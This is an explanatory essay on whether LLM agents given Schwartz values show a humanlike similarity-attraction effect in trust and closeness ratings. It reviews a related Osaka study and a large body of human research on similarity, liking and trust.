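# Value similarity and attraction between AI agents in simulated conversation

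## What the similarity-attraction principle says and how it is tested on AI agents

The similarity-attraction principle is the claim in social psychology that people like others more the more similar those others are to them. Researchers have begun to test it on AI agents. A researcher tells one agent to prize power and another to prize universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, and has them talk briefly about their hobbies. Each agent then rates how much it trusts the other and how close it feels to it. The researcher repeats this with other combinations of values and checks whether agents with matching values rate each other higher than agents with clashing values. Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) ran such an experiment at the University of Osaka, reported in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*.

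### Liking, trust, closeness and choice

"Attraction" can mean at least four different things. One is liking, which is a feeling about someone. Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate*, measured liking by telling students where a stranger stood on a political question, such as a tax on junk food, and then asking "How much do you like Keith Brown?" They also asked whether the student would want to be his friend, and treated the two answers separately because people often like someone without pursuing a friendship. The second question measured only willingness, since no student had to befriend anyone.

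UC San Diego's reference page *Trust* gives the definition that the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995: one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Trusting someone in this sense is different from liking them. A person can like a friend who is bad with money but not lend them any, and can trust an accountant with their tax return without wanting to be friends.

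Closeness is the sense of being connected to another person. It overlaps with liking but is not the same measure. In *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015) asked some 450 American adults about a person they knew. Closeness correlated at 0.56 with a standard liking scale and at 0.79 with a loving scale, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

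Finally, choosing a partner is a behavior. Across a population, it appears as homophily, which *Playing with Strangers* (Launay and Dunbar, 2015) describes as the tendency of individuals to associate with those most similar to them. Homophily alone is weak evidence of liking, since schools and employers also bring similar people together. Conversely, an agent that gives its partner the highest ratings on a questionnaire has not yet chosen that partner over anyone else.

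Similarity can be actual or perceived. Researchers compute actual similarity from two parties' separately measured or assigned traits. Perceived similarity is how similar one party believes the other to be. For example, the match between two people's answers to a values questionnaire is actual similarity, and one person's estimate of how alike they are is perceived similarity. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, organised a review of 313 laboratory and field investigations around this distinction. It matters because people may assume that a person they already like agrees with them. In that case, liking produces the perceived similarity, and a correlation between the two is little evidence for the principle.

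With AI agents, the researcher sets actual similarity before the conversation by assigning each agent a value. Perceived similarity, if agents can be said to perceive it, can only come from the conversation itself. Two agents assigned the same value could talk about gardening for ten turns without either one revealing that value.

### Schwartz's circle of values

To compare two agents' values, a researcher needs a list of values and a way to measure the distance between them. The Osaka group took both from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide how people judge actions and other people. Attitudes differ from values in having a specific object. A view on the junk-food tax is an attitude, while the concern for health or personal freedom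 behind it would be closer to a value. Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. He sorts the ten into four higher-order values, as follows.

| Basic value | Central goal | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
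| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
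| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order in which Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so the last row is next to the first. As the distance between two values on the circle grows, the motives behind them become less similar and more antagonistic. Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Conformity and tradition share one slice, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side.

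The order of values around the circle reflects the consequences of acting on them, since an act that serves one value tends to help or hinder others. Power and achievement are adjacent because both concern social esteem, gained through a dominant position for power and through successful performance for achievement, and because personal success usually strengthens a person's standing and authority too. Power and universalism are on opposite sides because it is hard to pursue control over people and resources while protecting everyone's welfare in the same act. Schwartz (2022) gives this pair as an example of a conflict that people experience almost everywhere.

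Sakamoto and colleagues used the circle to define three levels of similarity. A pair of agents has high similarity if both have the same value or if their values fall under the same higher-order value, as power and achievement do. It has low similarity if their values fall under opposing higher-order values, as power and universalism do. All other pairs have medium similarity. These levels are less precise than distance on the circle. For example, power and security are neighbours, but they fall under different higher-order values that do not oppose each other, so they count as medium, along with pairs that lie farther apart.

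The experiment takes a larger step when it applies Schwartz's circle to two parties who each pursue one goal. The circle describes what happens when one person tries to pursue two goals at once. Applying it to two parties is often harmless, since someone devoted to tradition and someone devoted to novelty will probably disagree about a good deal. But two people who both want to be in charge have identical motives, which puts them at the top of the similarity scale, and they want something only one of them can have. The similarity-attraction principle predicts that they will warm to each other, while ordinary reasoning about their interests predicts rivalry. Two universalists don't have this problem. Matching values therefore don't guarantee compatible aims, and this is clearest for power.

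The principle also predicts how ratings should vary across pairs. A power agent should rate an achievement agent above a universalism agent, and a universalism agent should rate a benevolence agent above a power agent. If every agent, including the power agents, rated the universalism agent highest, that would be a general preference for kind partners rather than an effect of similarity. A researcher can tell the two apart only by running many combinations and comparing how different agents rate the same partner.

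### What an agent has to go on

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. An LLM agent is an LLM instructed to act as one participant in an interaction. The instruction that tells it what kind of person to be is called a persona prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a retiree in India, an entrepreneur comfortable with risk and a devout rural voter.

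One of the Osaka persona prompts reads "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to power", followed by a definition of power in brackets. It gives no name, age, job or history, and no second value to balance power, although people in Schwartz's theory hold all ten values in some order of priority and trade them off. Researchers use a values questionnaire beforehand to check whether the model answers like someone with the value in its prompt.

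One agent opens the hobby conversation with a fixed line, "Let's talk about each other's hobbies. What are your hobbies?", and the two take turns until each has spoken five times. Both agents in the Osaka design run on the same model, but each receives different text that defines its character.

When an agent rates its partner, it has its own persona prompt, the conversation transcript and the questions. It does not have its partner's persona prompt, so it can infer the partner's values only from what the partner wrote. The agents have no faces or tones of voice to judge, no shared history, and nothing to lose by trusting each other. An agent can also draw on what the model learned in training, which very likely includes many stories about how ambitious or generous people get along, and may well include the psychological literature on similarity and liking. A high rating could therefore reflect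 how this particular conversation went, or it could be the model's prediction of the rating a person with such values would give, and the questionnaire provides no way to tell which.

The agent rates its trust in its partner on three items, "Can be trusted", "Can be relied upon" and "Can be entrusted", each on a five-point scale. These ratings measure the agent's opinion of its partner's trustworthiness, but they don't put the agent in the situation the 1995 definition describes, where it could lose something by trusting the wrong party.

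Sakamoto and colleagues measured closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, which consists of seven pairs of circles. In each pair, one circle represents the respondent and the other represents the other person. The circles range from not touching in the first pair to almost coinciding in the last, and the respondent picks the pair that best describes the relationship. The scale takes people less than a minute and can be used whatever the reason for their closeness. Launay and Dunbar used it for near-strangers, along with likeability ratings, by having people rate virtual partners with whom they shared traits such as musical taste or religion.

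Human answers on the seven-step scale help in interpreting agents' scores. In one of the studies by Gächter and colleagues, with 120 participants, people chose 5.2 on average when thinking of their closest relationship, 3.7 when thinking of a friend, and 2.3 when thinking of an acquaintance. An agent that picks the fifth pair of circles after a chat about hobbies is therefore reporting about as much closeness as people report with a spouse or best friend. This is reason enough to compare agents' scores across conditions and put little weight on their absolute level.

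Strictly, the similarity-attraction principle is about liking. Neither of the experiment's two measures assesses liking or how similar the agent thinks its partner is, so the experiment tests claims closely related to the principle.

### Two reasons to ask

Some researchers use AI agents to learn about people, because recruiting human participants is slow and expensive. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality? (2026)* describes persona prompting as a common way to build synthetic populations that stand in for participants. Zhou and colleagues list piloting surveys, replicating experiments and populating social simulations among the uses. If agents reproduced the way similarity works between people, a social scientist could test hundreds of pairings in an afternoon, including ones that would be hard to arrange with volunteers. For this purpose, agents are judged by how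 well they match human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is hard to know what a change in a model's answers means, even though changing the persona easily produces one. Hullman (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, notes that researchers have had limited guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about people.

Others are interested in the agents themselves, because agents now deal with one another on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, told an agent in a short chat what they liked to read, and had it negotiate trades with other people's agents. Such an agent needs some expectation of how its counterpart will behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what that expectation can be based on. Inside one organisation, the operator knows where each agent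 came from. Between organisations with a shared framework, an agreement binds the parties behind the agents. In an open setting, an agent has neither safeguard and can only infer trustworthiness from behaviour, which is easy to manipulate.

Value similarity would be a risky cue in such a setting. If agents trust partners more when they sound alike, anyone who can guess an agent's instructions can create a matching partner with a sentence in its prompt. The effect would also matter among cooperating agents. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) observes that each agent in a group implicitly decides how much of its limited budget to spend checking the others' work, and it measures trust by how much an agent reduces its checking of a partner with a good record. If agents on a team checked each other less because they shared values, they would let more errors through.

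The two purposes call for different evidence. A social scientist can use an agent's questionnaire answer if it matches what a person would have answered, even if the agent would never act on it. Someone who runs a marketplace of agents does not need them to resemble people, but has little use for an answer that does not predict what the agent checks, shares or chooses. Marketplace operators also need to know whether results from agents with a single exaggerated value apply to deployed agents, whose instructions usually concern a task and the wishes of an employer or customer.

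## Human experiments on similarity and liking

In most experiments on the similarity-attraction principle, people judge a stranger who does not exist. The psychologist Donn Byrne published the first of these "bogus stranger" experiments in 1961. The method produces large effects, but the effects are much smaller when two real people talk to each other, and in one study of four-minute dates the effect of actual similarity nearly disappeared. Two AI agents chatting about hobbies are more like the people on those dates than like Byrne's participants, so the size of the effect to expect from them depends on why the two kinds of study give different results.

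### The bogus stranger

Singh (2023) describes the procedure in *Validating Cognitive and Emotional Urges in Comprehending One's Surroundings*. Psychology students first fill in a survey about controversial issues, such as premarital sex. For each issue they tick one of six statements, which range from "very much against" to "very much in favor". Some time later, each student comes to the laboratory expecting to meet another student of the same sex. The experimenter gives them a survey supposedly completed by this other student, who does not exist. The participant reads it, forms an opinion of its author, and rates how much they would like to meet this person, get to know them or work with them. The experiment ends after these ratings.

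The experimenter fakes the stranger's survey, basing it on the participant's answers. To make the stranger agree on an issue, the experimenter ticks a statement one step away from the participant's, on the same side. To make the stranger disagree, the experimenter ticks the statement three steps away, which is always on the other side.

| Participant's answer | Stranger who agrees | Stranger who disagrees |
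|---|---|---|
| 1. Very much against | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Against | 1 or 3 | 5 |
| 3. Mildly against | 2 | 6 |
| 4. Mildly in favour | 5 | 1 |
| 5. In favour | 4 or 6 | 2 |
| 6. Very much in favour | 5 | 3 |

Every disagreement is therefore the same size, whatever the participant's own opinion. The participant does not see or hear the stranger or know their background, and the experimenter decides how much the two agree, so a difference in liking between participants who read agreeing and disagreeing surveys must come from the answers. Studies of friends and couples constantly face the concern that liking produced the similarity, but that cannot have happened here.

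In 1965 Byrne and Don Nelson combined results from experiments of this kind and found that liking rose in a straight line with the proportion of attitudes the stranger shared. SPSP's *Donn Byrne*, a tribute page from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the equation:

Y = 5.44X + 6.62

In the equation Y = 5.44X + 6.62, Y is liking on a scale from 2 to 14, and X is the proportion of shared attitudes, from 0 to 1. If a stranger agrees with the participant on nine of twelve issues, X is 0.75 and predicted liking is 5.44 × 0.75 + 6.62 = 10.70. If the stranger agrees on only three, predicted liking is 7.98. Predicted liking ranges from 6.62 at total disagreement to 12.06 at total agreement, a difference of 5.44 points on a scale with a 12-point range.

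The equation depends only on the proportion of shared attitudes, so it predicts that a stranger who shares three attitudes out of four will be liked as much as one who shares nine out of twelve. The line reaches the scale's midpoint of 8 when the stranger shares about a quarter of the participant's attitudes, so participants mildly liked a stranger who disagreed with them half the time.

Byrne had the equation engraved on a tie clip and regularly asked Singh, a former doctoral student, how well it fitted new data. But he meant it as a starting point. *On the Complexity of a Seemingly ‘Simple Attitude Similarity–Attraction Relation’* (2026) describes his approach as first establishing a basic relation between a stimulus and a response, then refining it. Much of that refinement has concerned why people like those who agree with them.

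### Why agreement might produce liking

One explanation is that people like those who agree with them because agreement validates their views. People want to know that their view of the world is correct, and they can check most opinions only against other people's, so each person who agrees gives them a little more evidence that they are right. Byrne favoured this account in the 1960s but by 1970 had dropped it for a simpler one based on reward, in which agreement feels good and people come to like whoever they associate with that feeling.

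Later researchers proposed explanations that rely more on inference. Participants may think their own opinions are sensible, conclude that a stranger who shares them is probably intelligent and decent, and so respect that stranger. Or they may expect a like-minded stranger to like them, and people tend to like those who like them.

If validation explains why agreement increases liking, agreement should matter most where nobody can look up the answer. The other explanations do not obviously predict this. Singh reports a 2017 experiment that tested the prediction by varying what the two people agreed about. Some participants gave attitudes, such as how far they were for or against the use of social networking websites. Others gave their confidence in a fact, such as whether the first such website was launched in 1997. Agreement increased liking in both groups, but more for attitudes than for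 facts. Agreement on attitudes also made participants feel more strongly that the stranger had confirmed their views. Byrne and two colleagues had found the same difference in liking in the United States in 1966.

This is good evidence that validation plays a part, but the evidence on how validation relates to reward is weaker. In a second experiment, the researchers varied only agreement, measured both validation and good feeling, and estimated how much of the effect on liking passed through each. They multiplied the strengths of the links along each route. The route from agreement to validation, then good feeling, then liking came to 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.13. The route with good feeling before validation came to 0.59 × 0.44 × 0.11, or about 0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Singh concludes that validation produces good feeling, not the reverse.

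The numbers do not really support that conclusion. The link between validation and good feeling is almost equally strong in either direction, at 0.46 and 0.44. Nearly all of the difference between the two orderings comes from the last step, because good feeling is tied to liking much more closely than validation is, and that would be true whichever came first. To establish the order, a researcher would have to change validation and good feeling separately and observe the effects.

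The two together also left about two thirds of the effect of agreement unexplained. When the researchers added a measure of trust, the unexplained part was no longer statistically significant. In a 2018 experiment, they manipulated good feeling and the stranger's apparent liking for the participant, and the combined effect of the two on attraction was mediated by trust. Agents in the Osaka dialogues rate trust but not liking. If trust is the last step before liking in people, these trust ratings are a reasonable place to look for a similarity effect, although they could also reflect things that have little to do with similarity.

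A different kind of test supports the expected-liking explanation. Singh gave thirty participants descriptions of four invented strangers, who agreed with them on everything or on nothing and had evaluated them either well or badly. The stranger's evaluation affected liking more than agreement did. In the standard procedure, participants don't know what the stranger thinks of them, so agreement is their only clue. In a conversation, a partner can give better clues by showing interest, laughing or paying a compliment, so people may rely less on agreement.

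An LLM agent could imitate the inference-based explanations using text alone, by treating a like-minded partner as sensible or likely to be friendly. The validation explanation involves a need for certainty, and the reward explanation involves a pleasant feeling. It is much less clear that an agent has either, though it can easily write like a person who does.

### Whether disagreement matters more than agreement

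In 1986 the psychologist Milton Rosenbaum argued that agreement does nothing for liking and that the whole effect comes from disagreement, which drives people away. Byrne's equation cannot settle the matter. If D is the proportion of attitudes two people do not share, then X is 1 − D, and the same line becomes:

Y = 12.06 − 5.44D

People may prefer strangers who share their attitudes because agreement attracts them or because disagreement repels them. To separate these explanations, Rosenbaum added a baseline in which participants rated a stranger without learning any of the stranger's attitudes. Participants liked an agreeing stranger about as much as this unknown one, and liked a disagreeing stranger less.

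An unknown stranger may not be neutral. If people assume that a fellow student probably thinks as they do, the baseline already includes much imagined agreement, and real agreement adds little. Byrne and two colleagues made this argument in a reply the same year.

A cleaner test holds the number of disagreements fixed and adds agreements. If a stranger disagrees on five issues and agrees on five, the proportion of agreements, X, is 0.5 and Byrne's equation gives 9.34. If the stranger disagrees on five and agrees on fifteen, X is 0.75 and the result is 10.70. If only disagreement mattered, the two strangers should be equally likeable. Smeaton, Byrne and Murnen ran a test of this kind in 1989 and found that liking increased with the number of agreements, so Rosenbaum's claim is wrong in its strict form.

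A weaker claim has held up better. *Attitudes and attraction* (Singh and Simons, 2010), a review of the evidence, concludes that disagreement does seem to affect liking more strongly than agreement does. It discusses two possible reasons. People may enter interactions optimistically, so that they already mildly like a supposedly neutral partner and their liking has more room to decrease than to increase. Or they may give dissimilar attitudes more weight when they form an impression. Byrne's line fits the first reason more easily, since a stranger who agrees exactly half the time scores above the midpoint. If the only effect were that disagreements weighed more heavily, that stranger should score below it. But the score could also just reflect participants' reluctance to give a fellow student a bad rating.

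This asymmetry matters for any experiment that compares only matched and clashing pairs, because a gap in ratings could mean that matching values raise them, that clashing values lower them, or both. An intermediate group helps, but it has the same problem as Rosenbaum's baseline, since an agent with no strong evidence about its partner may also assume the best.

### What happens when people talk

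The 2008 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues pooled 460 effect sizes. On average, attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity. The higher average for actual similarity comes from studies in which the two people had no interaction, where the correlation was 0.59. It was 0.21 in studies where they interacted briefly and 0.08, which was not statistically significant, in existing relationships. The correlation for perceived similarity did not vary with the amount of interaction.

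The square of the correlation between similarity and liking is the share of the variation in liking that similarity accounts for. That share is about 35% with no interaction, 4% after a short interaction and less than 1% in existing relationships.

Part of this drop comes from what "actual similarity" means in the no-interaction studies. In a bogus stranger experiment, the stranger does not exist. The participant reads only a list of attitudes chosen by the experimenter, so any agreement is hard to miss. The figure of 0.59 therefore shows how people respond to being told that a stranger agrees with them. Two people in a conversation may discover none of their agreement, or may discuss only the one issue on which they differ.

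In 1966 Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel repeated one of Byrne's experiments face to face and found that participants responded to whether the other person liked them but not to shared attitudes. Byrne and Griffitt (1966), in *Similarity versus liking*, replied that the experiment had compared levels of agreement too close together. When they repeated it with a wider range, shared attitudes and the other person's evaluation both affected liking even face to face, and weights taken from experiments without interaction still described the results.

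The "Coke date" study, which Byrne and two colleagues published in 1970, went further by sending pairs of students on short dates. Students with more similar attitudes liked each other more. However, the researchers had told the students that they were matched on a high or low share of their attitudes. Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013), in *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context*, object that this may have led the students to look for similarity, or to behave as they thought the researchers expected. Telling the students also tied actual similarity to perceived similarity, so the apparent effect of actual similarity could have come from perceived similarity.

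Michael Sunnafrank tested the effect of conversation directly in 1979. Participants learned that they would be working on a project with a stranger whose attitudes were either similar to or different from their own. Half of them then had a first conversation with this partner, and everyone rated the partner afterwards. The effect of similarity on the ratings depended on whether the two had talked. Sunnafrank later argued that interaction weakens the effect of attitude similarity and can eliminate it. A pleasant first conversation may be enough to do this, by showing participants that someone who disagrees with them is still easy to talk to.

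### Four-minute dates

Tidwell and colleagues let people discover any similarity for themselves. They recruited 187 undergraduates for eight speed-dating events. About eleven days beforehand, the students filled in a questionnaire about their personalities, attitudes, interests and backgrounds. At the event, each student had four-minute dates with eleven or twelve people of the opposite sex. After every date, they rated the partner's traits, how much the two had in common and how much they liked the partner. This produced 2,184 reports.

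The researchers calculated actual similarity on 26 characteristics by comparing the two partners' answers about themselves. They then estimated how well similarity on each characteristic predicted romantic liking, using a standardised coefficient where 0 means no relation. The average coefficient was 0.005. Similarity had a statistically significant effect for three of the 26 characteristics. For two of these, being dependable and being friendly, people slightly preferred partners who differed from them. The third was attitudes to casual sex, with a coefficient of 0.08. The coefficient was 0.04 for political conservatism and −0.01 for traditional values.

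A second analysis separated out how generous each rater was and how popular each partner was, leaving only what was particular to each pair. The average was then 0.020, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but would be too small to notice on any one date.

Perceived similarity predicted liking better than actual similarity did. For 14 of the traits, the researchers compared how students rated themselves with how they rated their partner. The average coefficient was 0.050, which is small but clearly larger than the one for actual similarity on the same traits. When the researchers instead measured perceived similarity with two general items, such as "My interaction partner and I seemed to have a lot in common", the coefficient was 0.75.

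The last number should be read cautiously because one of the four items in the liking score was about having had "a real connection" with the partner, and probably few students felt a real connection while thinking they had nothing in common. Tidwell and colleagues suggest that people may not distinguish general similarity from liking, or that the liking may come first. If people thought they were similar because they had noticed shared traits, the trait-by-trait measure should have predicted liking much better than it did.

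Actual similarity probably had a near-zero effect partly because four minutes gave people little time to learn about each other. Extraversion is easy to spot in a stranger, and it was the only one of the five broad personality traits for which similarity came close to having an effect. But earlier research had found that people can judge many traits with some accuracy within a few minutes of contact, including conscientiousness, intelligence and political leaning, and similarity in most of those traits made no difference on the dates. A 2009 speed-dating study by Luo and Zhang, with dates of about five minutes, also found no effect of actual similarity in interests, personality or attitudes.

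The speed-dating participants were young students looking for a date, and the liking score included sexual attraction, which has no counterpart in a chat between agents. People looking for a colleague or a friend may care more about shared attitudes. The studies that Montoya and colleagues counted as short interactions were more varied, and included job candidates and platonic acquaintances. Their figure of 0.21 is therefore probably a better guide to conversation in general than the speed-dating result, though some of those studies also told participants about the similarity in advance.

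The dating study also shows how a false similarity effect can appear even if nobody cares about similarity. Nearly everyone prefers an attractive partner, so attractive people like other attractive people, who are also similar to them. When the researchers left each partner's level of the trait out of the analysis, they found several similarity effects that were really preferences for appealing partners. *Is (actual or perceptual) personality similarity associated with attraction in initial romantic encounters?* makes the same criticism of the statistics in some earlier dating research.

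Similarity may still matter later in a relationship, even if it has little effect on first impressions. Tidwell and colleagues cite some research linking actual similarity to satisfaction and stability in couples, and suggest that it may do more to maintain relationships than to create attraction. *Why opposites don’t attract* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which matching political views tended to benefit couples. However, the average of 0.08 in existing relationships is a reason to be cautious about how much similarity helps. These findings also may not apply to agents that meet once and talk for ten turns, because they have no relationship to maintain.

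### Culture, and attempts to weaken the effect

Much of this evidence comes from North American students. Heine, Foster and Spina compared Canadian and Japanese participants in 2009 and found that similarity had a weaker effect on liking among the Japanese. The effect does exist in Asia, where the 2017 experiments on validation recruited their participants, and Singh presents those experiments as a replication of Byrne's American results in a new population. But its size seems to vary. This makes a "humanlike" effect in an agent harder to define, because an agent meant to represent a Japanese participant would exaggerate the effect if it closely reproduced the American results.

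Salas-Schweikart and colleagues tried to weaken the link between similarity and closeness by praising difference. Dolan (2024), in *Similarity-attraction proves to be a surprisingly unshakable psychological effect*, describes their four studies of 2,664 Americans in total. Participants said how similar they thought another group was to their own, and whether they would accept its members as friends, neighbours or colleagues. The groups were ethnic in the first two studies, Christian denominations in the third and political camps in the fourth. In the last three studies, some participants first read a text celebrating the differences between groups, some a text celebrating the similarities, and the rest read neither.

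People wanted more contact with groups they saw as more similar, and praising difference did not change this. The only exception was that Baptists who had read about similarities showed a slightly stronger link between perceived similarity and wanting contact than other Baptists did.

The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how similar participants thought the other group was, so the studies show only that a paragraph of encouragement does not weaken an existing correlation. They do not establish whether seeing a group as similar makes people want contact with it. Trustworthiness was also one of the seven things on which participants judged similarity. Someone who already thinks well of another group will probably rate it as similarly trustworthy and also accept its members as neighbours.

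### Predictions for a ten-turn dialogue

If LLM agents respond to similarity as people do, pairs with matching values should rate each other higher than pairs with clashing values after each agent has taken five turns talking about hobbies. The difference should be modest, and the best single estimate is the correlation of 0.21 for short interactions. A result close to zero would also be unsurprising, because it is hard to infer someone's values from their hobbies.

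With equal numbers of matched and clashing pairs, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings on a five-point trust item had a standard deviation of 0.7, that would be 0.3 of a point. The gap in points is useful alongside the standardised one because the standardised gap depends on how much ratings vary. People differ in mood, generosity and past experience, which makes any given gap smaller in standard deviations. Copies of one model with the same persona prompt probably vary much less, so a trivial difference in their ratings could produce a large standardised effect.

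A correlation near 0.6 would be similar to those in the bogus stranger studies, probably because agents with exaggerated values state them openly, so the transcript works like Byrne's forged survey. To check this, researchers could ask someone who has not seen the persona prompts to guess each agent's value from what it wrote. If the effect were just as strong in conversations where nobody could guess, the agents would have to be responding to something else, such as a similar writing style. Researchers could also show each agent a description of its partner's values instead of having them talk. Human studies suggest that this would produce a much larger effect than the dialogue does.

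The medium-similarity group should also help test whether dissimilarity affects ratings more than similarity does. If so, ratings should fall further from medium to low similarity than from high to medium.

A partner's warmth should matter more than its values. People in Singh's experiment cared more about how a stranger had evaluated them than about whether the stranger agreed with them, and the speed-daters responded far more to an attractive partner than to a similar one. An agent told to prize benevolence may well ask kinder questions about its partner's hobbies, so agents are likely to prefer kind partners in general, in addition to any effect of matching values.

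Perceived similarity should predict an agent's ratings better than the assigned values do. The assigned values should also affect ratings mostly through perceived similarity, so an agent that fails to notice that its partner shares its values should give that partner little or no extra trust. Testing this requires a question that was not in the Osaka questionnaire. An agent asked "How similar are you and your partner?" may only report how well the conversation went. It would be better to ask the agent how important power, tradition or benevolence is to its partner, because the researcher can compare the answer with the partner's persona prompt.

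## Shared values, trust and friendship outside the laboratory

Byrne's experiments were about opinions and liking, while the Osaka agents have values and rate trust. The closest research on humans is about why the public trusts the people who run nuclear plants or manage forests. Studies of friendship are also useful because they follow people for weeks or years, long enough for them to learn each other's values.

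### Trust in people who manage risks

Most people can't check whether a pesticide is safe, so they rely on the companies that make it and the agencies that regulate it. Earle and Cvetkovich argue that people trust those who seem to share their values. The traditional explanation is that people trust such organisations when they have evidence that the organisations are competent and responsible. Earle and Cvetkovich object that gathering this evidence is hard work, while a basic function of trust is to make a complicated world simpler.

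Cvetkovich and Winter, in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, explain how this "salient value similarity" works. A person facing a problem has a view of what is at stake and of which goals and means should guide the response. These goals and means are the salient values. The person infers the other party's values, then trusts that party if the values match their own and distrusts it if they don't. Two people can disagree about religion and still trust each other on forestry if both think that protecting a rare owl should come before selling timber. Trust depends on perceived similarity because each person is guessing the other's values.

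Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested the account by surveying students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values lead to trust in the people and institutions behind a technology, and that trust makes the technology's benefits seem larger and its risks smaller. The model fitted the students' answers very well for all three technologies. The students' judgements of risk and benefit were also related, and this relation weakened when the researchers held trust constant, as it should if trust shapes both.

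A survey like this cannot establish whether perceived shared values lead to trust. A student who already supports nuclear power may trust its operators for that reason and also assume that they have good values. In *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006) consider both prior attitudes and shared values as explanations for trust in regulators.

Shared values are also not enough to secure trust. Cvetkovich and Winter talked to Californians with a strong interest in how the US Forest Service protects threatened species. Some thought the agency shared their priorities but often failed to act on them. Those who blamed budgets or political pressure tended to trust it anyway, while those who thought it should have resisted the pressure tended to distrust it. In telephone surveys in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico, value similarity was the best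 predictor of whether people approved of the agency's work on threatened species, with a standardised weight of 0.43. The weight for a perceived gap between the agency's values and its actions was −0.27. When AI agents chat about hobbies, they have no actions to compare with each other's words.

Competence matters too, despite Earle and Cvetkovich's objection. In *Impact of value similarity on social trust in medical students* (2023), Kondo, Ichikawa and colleagues asked 658 adults in the Tokyo area about medical students as a group. Perceived ability was most strongly linked to trust, followed by perceived value similarity. On a scale from 3 to 15, participants rated the students' motivation at 10.6 but their own trust in the students at 7.5.

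The participants then read a short summary of how Japan trains and certifies medical students, and answered again. Trust rose by 1.1 points, perceived ability by 1.0 and perceived value similarity by 0.7. The rise in value similarity is a little odd, since the summary described a curriculum. It did mention professionalism, which may have conveyed something about values. But people may also have formed a better opinion of medical students overall and rated them higher on everything, much as the speed-daters seem to have done with partners they liked. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading the summary.

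### From institutions to two people talking

This account can also apply to individuals, since people can guess a neighbour's goals as easily as an agency's. *Trust and the communication of flood risks* includes value similarity as a source of trust in neighbours and emergency volunteers as well as in local government. People who trusted their local government saw less risk of flooding in their municipality (coefficient −0.41), while those who trusted the volunteers saw slightly more (0.16). Findings about trust in institutions may therefore need some adjustment before they apply to individuals.

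Kondo and colleagues make a related distinction between social trust, which is trust in a group such as doctors, and interpersonal trust in a particular doctor whom the patient knows. Someone judging a group has little information, much like a participant in a bogus stranger experiment. A conversation gives people other clues, so shared values explain less of their judgment.

Trust in a risk manager also concerns a particular problem, and the problem determines which values are salient. If the account is right, values should affect trust more when two people are about to divide money or plan a project than when they are talking about their hobbies and have no problem to solve together. The values that matter should be those that are relevant to the task, so two people who both value power might distrust each other as rivals.

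People often rely on each other without much trust in this sense. Cvetkovich and Winter describe "relational assurances", such as laws, a record of past performance, or eBay's buyer ratings and escrow accounts. A buyer with these protections has little reason to wonder what the seller values. The research on shared values is most relevant to encounters between strangers without such protections.

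### Students sharing a house

Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, wanted to observe how liking develops from the beginning. According to Converse, in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, this meant finding people before they knew of each other's existence. Newcomb wanted to test a theory about two people, A and B, and something they both have feelings about, X. If A likes B but they disagree about X, A is under strain, and can relieve it by liking B less, changing their own mind about X, or coming to believe that B agrees after all. The theory therefore predicts that agreement leads to liking and that liking leads to agreement, real or imagined.

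Newcomb rented a house for students who had just transferred to Michigan and did not know one another. Statnet's *Newcomb's Fraternity Networks* (2021) describes the data from 1956, when 17 men ranked each other by preference every week for 15 weeks, with one week missing. In *The Acquaintance Process* (1961), Newcomb concluded that men who had similar attitudes and values before they met tended to be drawn together as they got to know each other.

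A later repetition of the design gives a better idea of the effect's size. In *The Effects of Perceived and Actual Similarity in Values and Personality*, Curry and Kenny (1974) analysed data from six groups of eight students, with each group living in a unit with a shared living room. Five times over eight weeks, the students ranked seven kinds of interest by importance to themselves, including religion, athletics and politics (which the questionnaire described in terms of power and influence). They then guessed how each housemate would rank the same interests, and rated how much they liked each housemate from 0 to 100. The researchers could therefore compare actual and perceived similarity on the same list of values.

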